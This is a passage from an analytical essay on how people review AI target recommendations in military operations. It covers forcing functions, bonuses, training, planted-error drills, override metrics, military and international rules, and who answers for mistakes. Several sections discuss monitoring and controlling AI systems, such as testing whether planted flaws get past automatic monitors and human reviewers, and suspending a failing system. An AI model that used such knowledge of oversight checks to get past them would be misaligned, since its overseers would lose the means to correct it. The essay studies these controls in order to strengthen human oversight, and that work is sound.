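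Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) introduced these functions to research on AI advice. Participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

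| Choosing which ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Forced check | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The checks prevented a good deal of overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. When the AI was right, accuracy seems to have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%, so people probably rejected or missed more good advice. A force that fears wrong strikes more than missed targets might still accept that tradeoff. Even with the checks, people were far less accurate when the AI was wrong than those who worked without the AI.

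People's opinions were a poor guide to which design worked. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Interruptions also take time, and a 30-second wait on each of the 585 flags in the drone survey would total nearly five hours.

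### A second reviewer with separate sources

In Skitka's experiment, adding a person who watched the same screen did not help. A second reviewer should be more useful if they have different evidence, such as radio reports or public business listings, and do not see the first reviewer's verdict. This is an inference from how errors overlap, and none of these experiments tested it in targeting.

Mishra and colleagues cite two studies that give reason for caution about second opinions. In one, a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether it was right or wrong. In the other, unanimous AI advisers produced overreliance. When two reviewers disagree, someone therefore has to find out why before choosing between them. If a separate check takes ten minutes per building, checking a list of 1,000 buildings adds 167 hours of work. Checking only the 200 buildings nearest to schools,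 homes and hospitals would reduce that to 33 hours.

### Paying people to think

Under the effort model, people accept advice partly because working out a case themselves takes effort. Holstein and colleagues calculate that a bonus of λ ÷ P_H for each correct independent answer would cancel this effect, where λ is the effort measured in points and P_H is the person's chance of being right. For an analyst who is right 85% of the time and whose effort is equivalent to losing 1 point, the bonus is about 1.18 points.

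In an experiment on bonuses, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer for each image or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The other two earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen it themselves. For one of these groups, the bonus was 3 pence and applied to every image. For the other, it was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI had low confidence.

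| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's advice much less often, even where the AI was more accurate than they were. The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, but a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 correct answers each, against 16.3 without a bonus. Such a scheme might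 help an analyst with a fixed list and plenty of time, but it might not help one with a growing queue.

Some participants chose to answer "independently" and then copied the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Supposedly independent answers that matched the AI's were most common when every image carried a bonus, at 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several people admitted to copying. A force that rewarded independent judgment would need to hide the AI's answer until the analyst had recorded their own.

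### Training

Letting trainees see a system fail has the best experimental support of the training methods here. In Manzey's experiment, one early failure made students less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors than those who first saw its strengths, but came to underestimate the system. Training should therefore show failures and the conditions that cause them, such as snow, along with plenty of successes in good conditions. This takes a few hours per analyst but adds no time to decisions.

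Specific warnings seem more useful than appeals to duty. In a study of hiring software that Romeo and Conti describe, telling people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, and those who checked more made more accurate decisions. Stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. In another study, teaching non-experts about the subject itself helped them rely less on wrong predictions. General courses on AI have less support, since the West Point cadets' background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

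Knowledge of a system's limits also goes out of date when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which new software could push the nose down. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change well. The pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed, and two crashes killed 346 people. An analyst who learned that Maven struggles in snow needs to know whether the latest version still does.

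Manual skill needs regular practice. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, although many confusing alerts also contributed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, proposes scheduled work without the machine and regular tests of how many planted faults people catch unaided. Analysts who labelled video by hand for one shift in 20 would spend 5% of their time on it. Neither work tested such a programme, so the right amount of practice is unknown.

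### Measuring whether overrides are right

Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommendations to strike, of which 80 are wrong. Each unit rejects 100, an override rate of 10%.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 8 (10%) |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 920 | 28 (3%) | 92 (10%) |
| Share of overrides that were right | 72% | 8% |
| Errors left after review | 36 | 164 |

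Unit B does no better than it would by rejecting recommendations at random. A force can tell the units apart only if it knows which recommendations were right, including those the units accepted.

One way to find out is to plant cases with known answers. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether screeners notice. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for AI advice, in which an organisation would secretly add mistakes to a system's output, see who catches them, and warn or train those who don't. The paper reports no trial of this procedure.

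A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If an analyst catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If the analyst catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends combining many results and using a large, representative set of images. Reviewing 200 test cases at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours.

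Planted cases can also test the whole process, from noticing an error to correcting it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers, and how long it takes to notice, review and fix a flaw. At Minab, the 2019 correction never reached the targeting database. A force could test for this failure by planting an outdated building record and timing how long a correction takes to reach the database.

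Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous because it could lead to an attack if no reviewer recognizes a target as false. The software would have to stop every planted case at the review stage. For settings such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

Delayed truth checks avoid that danger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record how people reviewed a sample of AI-generated work, which defects came to light later, when, and how serious they were. A targeting staff could take random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations and have a separate team establish what each object was. The samples must be random because investigators otherwise hear mostly about disasters. They must also be large, because supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of cases are wrong takes about 300 checks without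 a single error, according to a rule in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). If each check takes two hours, that is 600 hours of work.

Decision times are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A median of five seconds is a warning sign if a competent check takes a minute, but a long review may only mean that the analyst was waiting for the button to unlock. When Mishra and colleagues made people spend at least 20 seconds on each car, participants still accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. A more informative measure is whether analysts slow down on difficult cases, as the students in Manzey's study did when they caught the aid's error.

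If analysts log a reason for each override, reviewers can later learn which kinds to encourage. They might find, for example, that overrides logged as "radio report says friendly" were correct 80% of the time and those logged as "looks wrong" only 15%. But if analysts must write a reason only when they reject advice, accepting it becomes the easier choice. Also requiring a short reason for a random share of approvals would reduce this pressure to accept.

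*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing its recommendations. That conclusion is fair only if the operator has seen enough cases. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who sees 200 recommendations has less than a 2% chance of encountering no errors, but with 20 recommendations the chance is 67%.

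People will adapt to all of these measures. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who fear being tricked may start rejecting good advice or turn to unmonitored AI tools. Wrong rejections should therefore count against the score too. Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes inserted images of weapons that appear to pass through a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. A screener who has learned to spot floating guns may score well and still miss a real one. Comparing the catch rates for planted and natural errors can reveal this problem. If a unit catches 90% of the planted errors but delayed checks show that it caught only 40% of the system's own errors, it has probably learned to recognise the tests, or the tests are too easy.

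## What military rules require, and whether override can be the main safeguard

The main rules on military AI don't require armed forces to test whether their people catch a system's errors, although they can run such tests. The rules mostly call for human judgment, oversight or training in general terms, and some apply to weapons but not to the software that recommends targets.

### US Directive 3000.09

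The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." Santoro notes in his essay for the Modern War Institute that this rule neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

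The directive's word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as Liang points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That flexibility can be useful. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely. The pilot's appropriate role is to watch. But a catapult launch is much the same physical problem every time, and no enemy is trying to deceive the computer. Because the directive sets no minimum, a two-second veto over a target could also pass as "appropriate".

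According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the directive counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. The group called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The directive mostly doesn't cover software that only recommends a target to the drone's crew. A panel of senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed that review.

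On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to use their judgment.

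The memorandum requires all national security AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it doesn't specify how often corrective action must work. Another clause prohibits suppliers from disabling an AI system that the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A company that discovered a dangerous fault could therefore report it but not switch the system off on its own.

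Congress has considered more detailed rules. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require ways to supervise and stop autonomous systems, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. The database could reveal a lot about overrides, because a wrong recommendation that an analyst catches is a near miss, and at present it may leave no trace beyond a rejection in the log. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

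The House committee's version is less specific but would extend Pentagon policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. The policy would then cover systems like Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the whole software-driven chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Either change would need a limit on which software it covers, since a digital map also influences targeting. Both bills were committee drafts in June, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would win final passage.

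### International texts and British policy

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It covers decision-support systems as well, and calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. But a state could comply by lecturing its analysts on automation bias without checking whether they then caught more errors. One reason to check is that background in AI made no clear difference in the West Point test.

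States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) describes the expert group's subject as technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", so an officer's review of a target list is at best on the edge of that subject. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its draft, known as the rolling text, sets out elements for a possible future instrument. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair presented revisions in January. Kahn notes that the draft, like the Political Declaration, refers to automation bias.

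The treaty's review conference was due to meet from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference*. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign called on it to authorise negotiations on a binding instrument. That mandate would only start talks, and officers would have no new duty until states had agreed on a text and joined it.

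Britain's policy on military AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a related policy document refers to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases come from a comparison by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. They leave open roughly the same question as the American wording. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is overseeing the system in some sense, but the phrases don't specify whether that is enough.

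| | Covers decision-support systems? | Sets a threshold or review time? | Requires proof that overrides work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not | No | Requires weapon tests, but no count of right and wrong overrides |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | Calls for training, but not for a test of its effect |
| UN rolling text | Not its main subject | No | No, and it is only a draft |
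| British "appropriate human oversight" | Yes | No | Not in that phrase |
| Duty to take precautions | Yes, in any attack | Whatever is feasible | No, but attackers must verify targets |

### The duty to take precautions

The rules in the last row of the table are the most demanding, although they are much older than military AI. Under customary international law, attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets and reduce foreseeable civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* cites both duties to argue for tighter rules on AI targeting.

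The duty to cancel obliges people to stop some attacks but never to start one. It helps only if evidence against the attack reaches them. A reviewer would have found no reason to cancel in the outdated file on the Minab school. The duty to verify is more useful here, since it requires attackers to look for evidence before they strike.

The word "feasible" in effect sets a minimum review time that varies with the circumstances. A two-hour check against new images is feasible when the target is a building that has been on a list for years, but not when a missile will arrive in 30 seconds. A force that gives reviewers 20 seconds per name because it wants more targets can hardly argue that a longer check was impossible. Planners who know that reviewers can't see the underlying evidence also should not count an approval as verification. These are interpretations, and a military lawyer might give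 more weight to the advantage of striking quickly.

The same commentary proposes a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would require suspending the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly. This rule would override the system as a whole rather than a single recommendation. It could prevent a flaw from causing the same harm again, but it could not prevent the first incident. An enemy might fake evidence of civilian deaths to get a useful system suspended, so the rule would need a quick way to test the evidence. If staff returned to older methods during the suspension, they might make more mistakes than the software did.

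### Whether context can be fixed in advance

None of these rules settles whether the last human decision should be the main protection against a wrong strike. One argument that it should be is that nobody can work out beforehand what a scene will mean. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes this argument about close ground combat in *We Shot the Wrong People*. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer the child's intent from the situation, whereas AI compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks more data won't remove this difference, and concludes that AI should inform lethal decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean.

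Santoro answers this kind of argument with the example of a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model could in principle use them too, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. He responds to the objection that every battle is new by arguing that a hurried person will probably also misjudge a situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data.

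His argument is strong when the soldier and the model have the same information, but it overlooks useful cues that never reach the model. Suppose a shopkeeper has just told the patrol that the van delivers his bread. Training on earlier vans could not give the model that fact, and the soldier who heard it should be able to stop the strike. The point about unfamiliar situations is also weaker than it looks. If neither the soldier nor the model can judge the van reliably, the best choice may be to hold fire. A person can often tell that a situation is strange even when the model gives it a score of 0.95.

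Ramos supports his case with a mistake of his own. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted enemy radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were hurt. This is a surprising example for someone defending human judgment, since he made the mistake despite having experienced soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed. He suggests that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the sources. That is a good argument for giving commanders better information, but it doesn't show that they would use it better than a machine.

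### Control through design and testing

If last-minute judgment is unreliable, the alternative is to make the important decisions earlier. Santoro wants doctrine, law and political leaders to settle the balance between missed threats and wrong strikes before anyone uses the system. That means choosing in advance the cost ratio that sets a threshold, so that two similar vans get similar treatment whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, rather than second-guess each target.

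Watching for a general failure takes time, and people may die before the pattern is clear. Suppose a system's recommendations are normally wrong 1% of the time, but a new type of civilian truck raises this to 5%. An operator who halts the system after the third wrong strike would do so after about 60 strikes on average. The same rule would also halt the system about once every 300 strikes when it is working normally. Halting after the first wrong strike would reduce the average delay to about 20 strikes, but it would also halt a normally working system about once every 100 strikes. These figures assume that the operator learns at once what each strike hit, which is rare in war. A person who checks targets one at a time could catch some of the wrong ones before the first strike.

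The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado supports Santoro in one respect, because tighter criteria in the software might have helped more than the crew's power to hold fire. But warnings from earlier Patriot tests never reached the crews, and control through design also fails if nobody acts on the test results.

### People at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that even people with good judgment can keep control. They break the case for combining people and AI into four steps: people have abilities that machines lack, machines have abilities that people lack, together they have more abilities than either alone, and so together they will perform better. They reject the last step, arguing that in a fast war a person becomes a bottleneck and finds ways around it.

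People may weaken human review of AI recommendations in three ways. They may approve many decisions as a single package. If each of 50 targets independently has a 98% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong, but the commander gives only one approval. People may also defer to the AI without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions alone or show them less information about each one.

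Hill and Gerras compare this to a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrapping chocolates can't keep up with a conveyor belt and hide the chocolates in their clothes and mouths. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. A commander who always sees an empty target queue could make the same mistake.

The article contains little measurement, but its prediction about deference is consistent with the finding that patent examiners granted more patents when they had less time. Controls can prevent some of the workarounds, for instance by locking the settings and limiting how many targets one approval can cover. The commander can also slow the pace of decisions by flying fewer drones. Hill and Gerras make the good counterargument that people may not control the pace in a high-intensity war. People don't control it during a mass drone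 attack, but they usually do when working through a list of buildings, so the argument weakens the case for human approval much more in air defence than in planned strikes.

Their alternative, an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk, is also untested. They suggest it might make more compassionate choices than a person with a decision aid, but the force that wanted faster approvals would also choose how much weight the AI gave to civilians.

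### Whether the targeting process is to blame

Crootof thinks arguing over people and machines misses the main cause of wrong strikes. US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in another strike in the country in 2021. She blames both strikes on confirmation bias, the tendency to read unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. A better check on target labels could prevent some of those cases, but not the other half, such as harm to bystanders near a correctly identified target.

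Her remedy is a better process with people responsible for running it. The Pentagon had hired about 166 staff to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan, before Hegseth dismantled the programme. She also notes that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the correlation doesn't prove that protecting civilians made the missions more successful. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two goals usually conflict.

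A good process still needs people to use it. The 2019 note about the Minab site did not help because no one choosing targets saw it. The officials who called off the raid on the Chinese ship needed both the evidence and the authority to stop it. Crootof could fairly reply that a targeting process is meant to supply both. Her argument is weakest for a crew with one minute to decide, although even then the process determines the crew's training and communications.

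In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Santoro, Hill and Gerras, and Crootof all agree. They differ on what to rely on instead, partly because they have different kinds of operations in mind.

### Who answers for a mistake

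Supporters of human approval also argue that it keeps someone responsible. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". After his platoon fired on the wrong location, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, so nobody had to investigate who had decided.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an officer wrongly accepts AI advice. The officer who approved the strike may blame the analyst who confirmed the label, the commander who set the threshold or the developer who chose the training data. NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable, but the clause covers civil liberties and privacy, not wrong strikes. Santoro would extend the military's existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to everyone involved. An engineer who followed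 sound procedures would face milder consequences than one who ignored a known fault. This is fairer than blaming only the person who approved the strike, but if ten people each made a small mistake, perhaps none of them will face serious consequences.

Crootof writes that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, and that a state is responsible only for an internationally wrongful act. She considers both standards appropriate, but together they can leave the victims of an honest mistake without a remedy. Most officers who make a bad decision are therefore more likely to face a reprimand or a damaged career than criminal liability.

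Those consequences differ for the two errors. An officer who wrongly accepts a recommendation has the support of the software's output and the staff who endorsed it, while one who wrongly rejects it makes that decision alone. A missed launcher is also more likely to be discovered than a mistaken strike on a farm truck.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the chance that a recommended strike is wrong, A the blame an officer expects for approving a wrong strike, and R the blame for rejecting a right one. An officer who wants only to avoid blame rejects the strike when q × A is greater than (1 − q) × R, which means when

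q > R ÷ (A + R)

Suppose the force considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed target and punishes officers in that proportion. If it discovered every error, officers would reject any strike with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, as the force would want. But if it discovers only one wrong strike in 20 and every missed target, the expected penalty for a wrong strike, A, falls from 9 to 0.45, while the expected penalty for a missed target, R, stays at 1. Officers then reject a strike only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 69%, so they approve some strikes that are more likely wrong than right, even though the penalties look strict on paper.

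Harsher punishment can make officers reject too many recommendations. If the force discovers every wrong strike and makes A 99 times as large as R, officers will reject strikes that are 98% certain. In air defence, however, a crew that wrongly holds fire may die, so it has a strong reason to accept a warning whatever the regulations say. Few officers make this calculation, but bail judges followed detention recommendations much more often just before an election, so fear of blame can change how people use advice.

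Finding more of the wrong strikes would correct the imbalance more than raising the penalty for the few that come to light. This is one reason to worry if, as Overton argues in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), Britain's Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm while planning more autonomous targeting. Investigators could also judge both approvals and rejections by whether the decision was reasonable given what the officer could have known. An officer who had good evidence for stopping a strike would then have a defence even if the truck turned out to be a launcher.

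Crootof proposes compensating civilians for accidental harm without requiring proof of a crime. Payments from the Pentagon's budget would put part of the cost on the institution that sets the thresholds and the number of reviewers. Staff might also report mistakes more readily if families could be paid without anyone being found guilty. The payments would have to be large enough for planners to notice, and someone would still have to find out whom a strike had hit.
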